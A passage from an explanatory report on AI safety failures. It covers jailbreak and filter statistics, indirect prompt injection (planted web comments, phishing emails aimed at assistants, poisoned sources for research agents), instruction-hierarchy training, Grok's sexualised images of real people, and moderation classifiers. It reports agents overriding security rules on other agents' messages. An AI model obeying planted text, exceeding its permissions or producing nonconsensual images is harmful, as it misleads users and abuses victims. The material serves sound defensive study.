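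A simple countermeasure worked well in a small test. When the researchers added a fixed safety reminder to every message that reached the target, only five of 900 messages from DeepSeek-R1 led to a maximum-score reply. They did not let the attacker prepare for the reminder, or measure how much less helpful it made the targets.

### What filters catch

These high success rates contrast with a study from ACL 2026, a conference on computational linguistics. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, argue that earlier research may have overestimated the practical success of jailbreaks by testing models without the filters that usually surround them. They write the full system as

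Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

where P is the user's prompt and the two filters are guard models on the input and the output. A jailbreak succeeds only if it passes both and the answer is still harmful.

The researchers collected 417 distinct harmful requests and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. They ran ten published jailbreak techniques against seven models, and checked the prompts and answers with six filters. At least one filter could detect nearly every technique. The table shows how the filters performed on ordinary requests, and on an automated attack that succeeded on 98% of requests against an unfiltered model, Mistral-7B.

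| Filter | Ordinary harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Attack attempts that passed undetected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 77% | 5% | 28% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 8% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 55% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 11% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 99% | 14% | 1% |

PromptGuard's detections mean little because it also flagged every harmless request. The evidence for filters therefore comes mainly from o3, a general reasoning model that the researchers used as a filter, and from LlamaGuard, which missed more attacks but flagged fewer harmless requests. Checking one sample with o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one US cent.

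"At least one filter" is also an easier standard than a real service has to meet. A service has to choose its filters before it knows which attack is coming. It could run several and block anything that any of them flags, but then their false positives add up. If the errors of the five filters other than PromptGuard were independent, together they would block

1 − (0.95 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.88 × 0.86) ≈ 36%

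of the harmless requests in this test. Real errors overlap, so the share would probably be lower, but it could not fall below the 14% that o3 flags alone. Everyday requests should cause fewer errors than these, which the researchers had deliberately matched to harmful topics. One of the harmless requests that filters flagged was for a poem about the Holocaust and the Nazi party.

Filters caught attacks that left obvious traces in the prompt more often than attacks that produced natural-looking text. One natural-looking attack, which rewrites a request as part of an innocent-looking task, succeeded on 85% of requests against Mistral-7B without filters. OpenAI's moderation filter missed more than half of those successful prompts at the input stage, while the o3 filter missed hardly any.

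The study also tested a gradual-escalation attack, which succeeded on 43% of requests to GPT-4o without a filter. With LlamaGuard in place, only 4% of attempts passed undetected. Xin and colleagues explain that the final harmful answer remains detectable however slowly the conversation reaches it. But LlamaGuard flagged 95% of the inputs and only 11% of the outputs, which suggests that it detected the attack mainly from the prompts. An attacker whose messages all looked innocent might therefore have done much better.

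A prompt can pass a filter and still fail to produce harmful content. One attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 9% of requests when no filter was in place, yet 42% of its attempts passed OpenAI's filter undetected. Many of those attempts must have produced nothing harmful, so the share that passed undetected can make a filtered system look weaker than it is.

### How both results can be true

The ten techniques in the pipeline study were fixed, and most were designed to beat a model's safety training without knowledge of which filter would be used. Xin and colleagues also tested an automated attack on Mistral-7B that took the filter into account. It kept searching until the answer was both harmful and able to pass OpenAI's moderation filter. This raised its success rate from 28.4% to 88.3%, not far below the 97.6% it achieved with no filter.

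The researchers take this as evidence that filters make an attack take more work even when they fail to stop it. But the average rose only from 2.03 rounds of search to 3.42, which is little extra work for a script. The test covered one of the weaker filters, so it doesn't show how well o3 or LlamaGuard would have held up. GAO's investigators and the reasoning models in the *Nature Communications* study could also respond to each refusal, which helps explain why they did so well.

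Testing a model alone also gives a different result from testing a product. Hagendorff and colleagues gave each target a one-line system prompt and no separate filters, and they suggest that additional models could screen out the most harmful replies. The pipeline study added such filters, but the researchers assembled the system themselves, mostly from small open models. GAO tested commercial chatbots with all their protections in place, which neither study did, and all four products failed. Filters in a product therefore do not guarantee safety, though they may have made the investigators spend more time and send more prompts than a bare model would have required.

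Even without filters, an attack's success rate can differ greatly between models. In the pipeline study, one automated attack succeeded on 97% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo and on none of those to GPT-4o. A published success rate therefore applies only to the attack and model tested.

The number of attempts can change the result even more. In the experiment with reasoning models, each request was tried in 36 conversations with ten replies each, for a total of 360 replies from the target models. Only 7.89% of replies received the maximum score in the cybercrime category, where attacks did best, and 2.31% did in the drugs category. Yet nearly every request got at least one maximum-score reply.

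The formula for repeated attempts shows how this can happen. If each of the 36 conversations had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.9³⁶ ≈ 98%

The true chances of success varied greatly between models and were not independent, but the same experiment can still support a rate below 10% per reply and one of 97% per request. The per-reply rate is more relevant to a company that wants to know how much harmful text its model produces under attack. The per-request rate applies to an attacker who can switch between models and needs only one to fail. For an attacker restricted to Claude 4 Sonnet, two of 70 requests succeeded.

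### When the judge is also a model

Large studies produce too many answers for people to read, so researchers usually use an LLM to judge which ones are harmful. A jailbroken model may give a confident answer to a forbidden question, but one that is vague, wrong or unusable. A judge that only checks for refusals will count that answer as a successful jailbreak, and a judge that only checks whether the text is harmful may do the same.

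Repeated attempts make this problem worse. If a judge wrongly accepts just 1% of useless answers, the reported success rate per request will rise with the number of attempts, even if the model never gives real help.

Using several judges and a strict standard reduces the risk. In the preprint of the study on reasoning models, *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), the researchers explain that they averaged the scores of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. They measured how well the three agreed in two ways. The first, the intraclass correlation, was high at 0.883 on average. The second was Cohen's kappa,

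κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often two judges agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average was 0.516, which the researchers describe as moderate. If chance alone would make two judges agree half the time, that corresponds to agreement in about 76% of cases.

Scores of 4 from one judge and 5 from another count as partial agreement in the intraclass correlation, but as disagreement in the usual form of kappa. Since only a 5 counted as a success, the judges could broadly agree on how harmful a reply was and still disagree on whether the jailbreak had worked. Hagendorff and colleagues chose not to compare their success rate with those of other studies, because each study defines a jailbreak differently.

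The pipeline study used only GPT-4 to judge whether an attack had succeeded. GAO asked human experts, including a bomb squad commander, whether the information would work. Expert review gives much stronger evidence that an answer is dangerous, but it takes so much time that GAO could examine only four plans, while the automated judges scored thousands of replies.

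## How does prompt injection produce content the user never asked for?

In an indirect prompt injection, the user makes an ordinary request, but text planted by a stranger changes the answer. In a jailbreak, the user wants the harmful answer. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) count up to three parties to an LLM product: the developer who builds it, the person who uses it, and whoever wrote the outside material it retrieves. A filter that checks the user's message for harmful requests won't catch an indirect injection, because the user's request is harmless.

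### A summary with a planted comment

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise the comments under a lentil soup recipe. Three comments discuss the soup, but in the fourth a kitchenware seller asks that any summary of the page end by praising a particular pan. The assistant's software fetches the page, labels it as outside material and adds it to the sequence that already contains the system prompt and the user's request. The model then predicts the summary one token at a time, and the seller's comment can affect each prediction just as the user's request can.

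A good summary would leave that comment out, or mention that someone was advertising a pan. But the comment is worded as a request, and training has taught the model to continue requests with text that fulfils them. If the model does that here, the summary ends with praise for the pan, and the user may assume it came from people who had cooked the soup. A different comment could make the model add an insult, a false health claim or a link to a scam.

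A direct injection, as in the translation app, works in the same way, but there the developer gets the unwanted result.

The planted text doesn't have to look like an attack. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a sixth that a reader could not see on the page. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but still solved the sixth question.

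### Why a database can keep data and instructions apart

Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. For a website that looks up customers by name, the programmer writes the database command with a blank for the name, and the visitor's text can only fill that blank. If the text contains code, the database searches for it as a name instead of running it. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare because of better defaults and approaches.

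An LLM does not fix the meaning of the command before it reads the data. It also can't ignore the data, because a summary has to depend on the page. The comments should determine what the summary is about but not which task the model performs, and both kinds of influence act on the same next-token probabilities. Training can make a model keep these influences separate more often, but it can't guarantee that separation the way a parameterised query does.

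David C therefore prefers to compare the problem to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what they can do.

### How a model infers who is speaking

Developers do mark where each piece of text comes from, using the role tags described earlier. Ye and colleagues tested whether those tags determine how a model represents text internally. They wrapped neutral passages from the web in the tags for each of five roles in turn: system, user, tool output, the assistant's answer and the model's own reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to identify the tags from the model's activations. Because the words were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only how the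 tags changed the activations.

The researchers then used the probes on 200 real conversations in four open models. They relabelled users' messages as tool output, the label a command would carry if it arrived in a web page. The probes still gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and the tool role never reached 20%. Inside the model, text that sounded like a user's looked much the same as text that came from one. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

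The probe also registered a passage less strongly as part of the system prompt the further the passage was from the start of the input, and adding real system tags did not change this. This could explain an earlier finding that system prompts have less effect as they get longer.

Role confusion also predicted whether an attack would work. Ye and colleagues hid one unwanted command in web pages, varied the words around it, and asked an AI agent to summarise the pages. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when it registered the command least strongly as user text and 70% when it did so most strongly. In a separate jailbreak test, the researchers reworded planted text to remove its imitated style but keep its argument. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that style causes the failure.

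A model could resist an injection by recognising that the text came from a web page, however the command is worded. It could also recognise a familiar kind of attack, but this fails when the wording is new and can lead the model to mistake its user's legitimate requests for attacks. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models mostly rely on recognising familiar attacks. They studied only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, though, so the largest models may be better at distinguishing a user's instructions from text that came from elsewhere.

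The tags still have some effect. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives text with a privileged label more influence, so an injection becomes more powerful when software wrongly gives outside text that label.

### When the user sees nothing wrong

An AI agent may take many steps on a user's behalf, but the user often reads only its final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 41 scenarios. In most of them, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave no sign of it in the reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

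The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and against several model families, which suggests a weakness in how LLMs follow instructions rather than a fault in one company's product.

Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers often lack that information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often such attacks happen. The companies have since released newer models.

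People are already planting such text outside competitions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) confirmed injections on thousands of web pages, most of them based on a few recurring templates. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (October 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. These findings don't show how often AI assistants follow the planted instructions.

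### The instruction hierarchy

Role tags rank instructions, but a model has to learn to obey that ranking. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to do so and called the ranking an instruction hierarchy. Lower-ranked instructions are often acceptable, as when a customer asks a car-sales chatbot to speak Spanish, so the model has to follow those that fit the higher-ranked ones and ignore the rest.

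For instructions that fit together, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. They treated every instruction in a web page as one to ignore.

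The training made GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 63% more robust in the main tests, and up to 34% more robust against kinds of attack left out of the training. The model also refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues thought it was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

OpenAI later separated its own system message from the developer's instructions, which gives four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and works down the ranks. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i, then

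Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A lower-ranked instruction can narrow the choices that higher-ranked ones leave open, but cannot overrule them. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an AI maths tutor whose developer told it not to give away answers. If a student asks for just the answer, no response can satisfy both the developer's instruction and the student's, so the model ignores the student's and offers a hint.

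Taken literally, the rule does not cover planted instructions that are compatible with those above them. The planted comment is one example, because a summary that ends by praising a pan is still a summary. Howard's hidden question did not contradict the request for worked answers either. A model that ignores every instruction in retrieved text would avoid this problem, but it would be of little use to someone who asks it to follow the steps in a manual.

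Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini against another LLM, which kept revising messages that conflicted with GPT-5 Mini's instructions. The tasks, such as never revealing a PIN, were simple enough for a short program to grade. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the score on a fixed set of prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%. The model also improved on attacks and tasks that were not in the training data.

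The retrained model could still fail when attackers adapted. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 people, offered them bounties and let them refine their attacks on the same kinds of simple task. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, or 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked its responses. Only 0.4% of attempts against the retrained model worked, but the attackers averaged 52 attempts per task. An attacker LLM trained against the model also kept improving. The retraining slightly reduced ordinary chat quality, and the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

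Some failures come from gaps in the training examples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA lacked examples of conflicts between two complete tasks. In one test, a small model had to translate a French text that contained a question about a biology experiment into Korean. The model answered the question instead of translating it.

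Chen and colleagues trained two small models on 9,544 conflicts of this kind. Resistance, measured as performance with a conflict divided by performance without one, rose by 34.3 percentage points for one model and 19.4 for the other. Average performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the new training.

Agents also receive text from more kinds of sources than the hierarchy covers. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that current training uses fewer than five ranks and that it is unclear whether models can handle more. Messages from other agents are one difficult case. Chen and colleagues cite a recent incident in which OpenAI agents broke into parts of the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure during an evaluation, after some of them treated other agents' messages as permission to override their security rules.

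### When the planted text is only a claim

Even a model that ranked instructions perfectly could repeat a false claim. If the pan seller had posed as a satisfied customer, the comment would have contained no instruction for the model to ignore. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies this problem in deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a report with citations.

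They first put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where the public supplies the content. The systems repeatedly retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions about products. A single planted comment could therefore affect many reports, even if its writer did not know what anyone would ask.

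The researchers tested this without posting anything online. Their software intercepted the search results and, whenever a chosen page appeared, added about 13 words promoting something they had invented. In one example, a report on Mexican restaurants in Austin called a nonexistent restaurant "highly recommended" and cited a Reddit thread. The table shows the results when they altered one page per topic.

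| System | Retrieved the altered page | Cited it in the report | Named the invented item | Named it, if the page was retrieved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% | 38% |

The figures in the last column are the most striking, but they count only runs in which the agent retrieved the page. Across all runs, between 22% and 37% of reports named the invented item. The topic also made a difference. Whenever STORM retrieved the altered page, it named an invented roadside-assistance service but never an invented cryptocurrency. All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, so a system built on a current model might behave differently.

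After an early version of the study became public, moderators of online forums about medical supplements said people were already attempting such manipulation. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 supplement questions, adapted from forum posts, through Co-STORM. The planted text reached the agent in 99 runs, and 46 reports (10%) mentioned a compound that does not exist.

Attacking commercial systems would have meant publishing false information on the live web, so the researchers only counted those systems' citations. Material posted by users made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% of those in OpenAI Deep Research's. These figures don't measure how easily a planted claim would get into a report.

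Planted claims were hard to detect because they read more fluently than ordinary posts, so a filter for garbled text would have removed ordinary posts instead. Blocking the sites stopped the attack but also discarded genuine first-hand advice. It lowered the measured quality of Co-STORM's reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although Zhang and colleagues doubt that their measure captures what the reports lost.

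Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how long planted posts would survive real moderation. If a moderator removes a post before a search engine indexes it, it never reaches the agent. The success rates therefore apply only to posts that stay up long enough to appear in search results.

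## Why have image generators produced so much abuse?

The victim of an abusive image is often someone who never used the AI, such as a classmate or an actress whose photo a stranger found online. The best-documented wave of this abuse began in late December 2025 on the social network X. Grok, a chatbot, undressed people in photographs when users asked it to, and many users did not need a jailbreak to get these images.

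### What a picture does not show

The harm in a picture can depend on facts outside it, such as whether the person is real, how old they are and whether they agreed, whereas the words of a threat usually contain most of what makes it harmful. A filter that has only the pixels can't distinguish a photo that a woman edited to show herself in a swimsuit from an identical picture that a colleague made of her without asking.

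In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied 50,041 public conversations in which Grok had made an image. They confirmed 1,526 cases where a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied, but they could not verify consent in any of them. Their best evidence was the user's wording. In 57 cases the user claimed to be the person in the photo, and in the other 1,469 the user referred to someone else.

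The request can also look harmless, because a clothing retailer might legitimately ask for a different outfit, pose or fabric. In about three-quarters of the confirmed cases, users combined two or more kinds of change. Some supplied one picture of a person and another of a costume, so the written request revealed little on its own.

Three of the researchers labelled the same 200 conversations. Even with the whole conversation to read, they sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate, or whether the original and edited versions showed the same people. A human reviewer confirmed only 58% of the 2,643 conversations that their AI screening model flagged.

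Abuse is also easier when an image generator can start from a photo. According to Fontana and colleagues, someone who wanted a fake nude used to need a special tool and a photo of the victim, then had to make the image privately and post it elsewhere. On X, the victim's photo was often already posted, and Grok posted its reply publicly.

### Three checks and their gaps

A provider can check the request, the uploaded photo and the finished image. The simplest way to check the request is to search it for forbidden words. A classifier can also catch requests that avoid those words, but *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) notes that such classifiers perform poorly on risky content unlike their training data. Neither method can detect much when the wording is innocent.

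OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends screening uploads with hash matching, which computes a kind of fingerprint for each image and compares it with those of known child abuse images. It also recommends classifiers to detect abuse images that nobody has catalogued yet. But a fake nude is usually made from an ordinary photo, which should pass both checks.

A check on the finished image doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request, but it can miss anything outside its categories. *InGuard* (2026) gives the example of the safety checker built into the image generator Stable Diffusion, which flags sexual content, and says developers may have to adapt such tools to cover gore. A nudity detector could also pass a sexualised picture of a real person who is clothed.

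OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how two of these checks work together. OpenAI used 3,112 prompts designed to produce prohibited images, then used an AI grader to identify which results broke the rules. It tested the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before generating an image, and repeated the prompts in thinking mode to collect enough violations.

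| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the request check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of those, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of those, missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

If the two checks failed independently in standard mode, both would miss

(1 − 0.772) × (1 − 0.873) ≈ 2.9%

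of the prohibited images. The actual figure was 3.9%, so the checks overlapped somewhat in what they missed, but each still caught many images that the other did not. In thinking mode the checks caught a smaller share, yet the overall result was about the same. Between 0.8% and 0.9% of all the generated images were prohibited and undetected in either mode, because the thinking model turned more of the requests into harmless pictures in the first place.

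For the next version, OpenAI added a check of the uploaded photo and the request together, a combination that separate checks can miss. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that 1.09% of hostile prompts still led to a prohibited image with one of the new models and 1.41% with the other, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. These differences were not statistically significant. The contributions of the model and the filters varied widely by subject. With the first of the new models, 87.7% of the prompts about hate produced a safe image. Only 10.4% of the sexual prompts did, and the filters blocked nearly all the rest.

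OpenAI ran these tests on a fixed set of its own prompts, so the results don't show how well the checks would work against an attacker who adapts to them. Other companies' products did much worse in other tests. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results on 52% of a public set of test prompts, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on 40%. Nano Banana Pro often altered a request to make the picture safer, while Seedream relied on blocking requests and tended to produce highly toxic images when one got past its filters. XSafeAI used different prompts and standards from OpenAI's, so these results can't be used to rank the three companies.

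### Millions of images in nine days

Grok's maker, xAI (now SpaceXAI), also owned X and gave the chatbot a public account there. Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026) reports that on 24 December Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, encouraged people to try Grok's new image editing. A week later he posted a Grok-edited picture of himself in a bikini.

Requests then surged. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Users asked Grok to remove the clothes of women and children in real photos, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. Some of the women were celebrities, and others appeared to be ordinary X users. One woman who found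 a sexualised picture of herself demanded its deletion and wrote that she had never given permission.

The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 of Grok's posts and another to identify the sexual ones, then checked a selection by hand. It conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that also tested chatbots on violence, made a broader estimate. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had made over 11 days, and used an AI tool to help sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts: 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children. CCDH then scaled these numbers up to the full total:

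12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

101 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

A random sample this large gives the first number to within about 1%. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives it a 95% confidence interval of about 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH's definition of a sexualized image matters more than sampling error. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it covered photorealistic people in underwear or swimwear as well as in sexual positions. CCDH did not examine the prompts, so its estimate combines edited photos of real people with pictures of people who don't exist. The Star's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualised images, research says* (2026) adds that the group did not say how many images lacked consent. The three million is therefore not a count of people undressed against their will,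 though if even a small fraction of the images were nonconsensual, that would be a great deal of abuse. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak, according to Conger and colleagues.

X was also slow to remove the images. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on 15 January, and that images stayed available at their direct URLs after X removed the posts.

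### What xAI changed

X at first held users responsible. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported on 5 January that the company had threatened to suspend people who made illegal images but had announced no changes to Grok. On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly.

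On 14 January, X said it had blocked the Grok account from editing photos to put real people in revealing clothing. DW reported that the block also applied to paying subscribers. X also promised to stop users generating images of people in bikinis or underwear, but Channels TV (2026) noted that this would apply only where such images are illegal. Conger and colleagues then found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual content in private.

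Fontana and colleagues collected their conversations between 19 February and 27 March, when both limits were already in force. The 1,526 confirmed cases made up about 3% of the conversations in which Grok made an image, and they continued throughout the period. The 3% covers only explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled. It can't be compared with CCDH's 65%, because CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of someone in swimwear. Fontana's team had no earlier data collected in the same way, so they could not tell whether the limits had reduced the abuse.

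A few users were responsible for many of the cases. Of the 839 users involved, 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases, and nine users accounted for a fifth. Suspending those nine might have prevented many cases even without better image filters. About 81% of the targets appeared to be women or girls. An AI model classed nearly a quarter of the targets as private individuals, but it assigned these roles correctly only about half the time.

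In June 2026, WIRED reporters still found dozens of sexualised deepfakes on Grok's website. The images showed celebrities and an American politician, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which adds that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that some of the images looked photorealistic, that some became unavailable after WIRED asked about them, and that users had learned to describe scenes indirectly instead of asking for them outright.

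### Plain requests and defeated safeguards

That indirect wording is a jailbreak, but much of what happened in January didn't require one, because there was often no restriction to get around. X announced in mid-January that it would "no longer allow" requests for real people in bikinis, which implies that it had allowed them before. People who made those earlier requests were using the product as designed. The failure was in product policy, meaning the company's decisions about what to offer, to whom and with what limits.

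The images of children are a partial exception. Grok's published rules prohibited helping anyone who clearly intended to create such material, and this prohibition took priority over all other instructions. But other parts of the same rules weakened it. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* found that they included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that the word "girl" did not necessarily mean a child.

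Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built". The article cites internal documents that reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. This is a critic's account, and investigators and courts are still examining what the company did. But the evidence from X supports the broader point, since the company cut the number of images by restricting who could make them, without first solving the problem of jailbreaks.

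ChatGPT's failure in June 2026 was different because OpenAI already prohibited the kinds of images it produced and had filters to stop them. Mindgard, a British AI security company, told the BBC that a simple prompt could make the latest public version of ChatGPT produce sexualised images and scenes of graphic violence. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers said small variations of the prompt still worked, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). The BBC's article, republished by Graphic Online as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, includes a redacted image that Mindgard made after OpenAI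 said it had dealt with the prompt.

The BBC's report came two months after OpenAI published its results for Images 2.0, in which over 99% of hostile prompts ended safely. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI measured how its checks handled a fixed set of prompts, while Mindgard looked for a prompt that the checks would miss. Mindgard's finding shows that the weakness existed, but not how often ordinary users ran into it.

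In July, the same jailbreak worked on Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the prompt never explicitly asked for sexual or violent content, so a check on the request alone would have had little to detect. Grok already had a record of fulfilling abusive requests that users made openly, and the jailbreak showed that its safeguards also failed when users hid what they wanted.

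## How does AI moderate content, and how far do platforms rely on it?

Large platforms already let software remove most rule-breaking posts without a human check. Automated systems took down 94.1% of the roughly 104 million uploads that TikTok removed in the EU in the first half of 2026, according to Drecksler (2026). That year, LLMs began to take over the cases that this software used to pass to people.

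### Matching known files

The simplest method is the hash matching described earlier, which compares a fingerprint of each upload with those of files that someone has already judged to break the rules. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Meta's open-source PDQ, for example, turns each image into a 256-bit hash. Two unrelated images differ in about 128 bits on average, and the software reports a match when fewer than a set number differ.

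Matching takes few resources and produces few errors, because a person has already made the difficult judgement. It works best on material that people share repeatedly. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent the US centre for missing and exploited children over two million reports about shared or re-shared photos and videos of child sexual abuse, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). But matching can't detect a picture that nobody has catalogued, such as a newly generated fake nude.

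### Classifiers and thresholds

A trained classifier can judge posts it has never seen, and gives each one a score between 0 and 1. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 posts that score 0.8 really do break the rule. The platform still has to choose the threshold at which it acts, and two measures show the effect of that choice:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = violating posts caught / all violating posts

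Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall. The best balance depends on how bad the platform considers each error. Suppose a missed violation costs M and a wrongful removal costs W, in whatever units the platform likes. For a post with a calibrated score of p, removal is the better choice on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p > W / (W + M)

If the platform considers a missed threat nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, it should remove anything that scores above 0.1. If it considers wrongly removing a joke nine times as bad as leaving up a mild insult, the threshold for insults should be 0.9. How bad each error is relative to the other is a policy decision that can't be derived from the formula. Meta made such a decision in 2025, when it changed its enforcement to reduce wrongful removals and focused its proactive searches on illegal content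 and the most severe violations.

A platform can also set two thresholds. It automatically removes posts that score above the upper one, leaves up posts that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person or a slower model. A narrower middle band saves reviewers' time but leaves more doubtful cases to the classifier. Posts can also reach a person because a user reports them or appeals, or because the consequences are serious.

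On the biggest platforms, such as TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and X, classifiers normally moderate content first, while people mostly review edge cases and appeals and, increasingly, label training data (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*).

LLMs are taking on some of that labelling too. Kath and colleagues describe an experiment in which several LLMs voted on whether texts showed media bias, producing 48,330 labels. Small classifiers trained only on these labels performed about as well as classifiers trained on experts' labels, and better than the individual LLMs that voted. Kath and colleagues expect the method to work for abuse as well. A majority vote can cancel out one model's odd mistakes, but not a bias that all the models share, such as the over-labelling that Kath and colleagues link to safety training.

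### Guard models with a list of harms

A guard model is usually an LLM that its developer has trained further to judge text against a list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard reads the list along with the text, labels the text safe or unsafe, and names the category if it is unsafe. Google's ShieldGemma covers sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. It answers a yes-or-no question about whether the text breaks a given rule, and the developer can turn the probabilities of the two answers into a score:

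score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

The developer can then set a threshold, just as with an ordinary classifier.

Both companies built these models mainly for chatbots, but a platform can also run them on posts. However, a platform's rules rarely match a ready-made list of categories. A forum for cancer patients, for example, may want to allow graphic medical photos and ban adverts for miracle cures. A developer can edit the list that Llama Guard reads, but the model learned from examples labelled under Meta's categories, so it may apply an unfamiliar rule less reliably.

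### Policy-as-prompt

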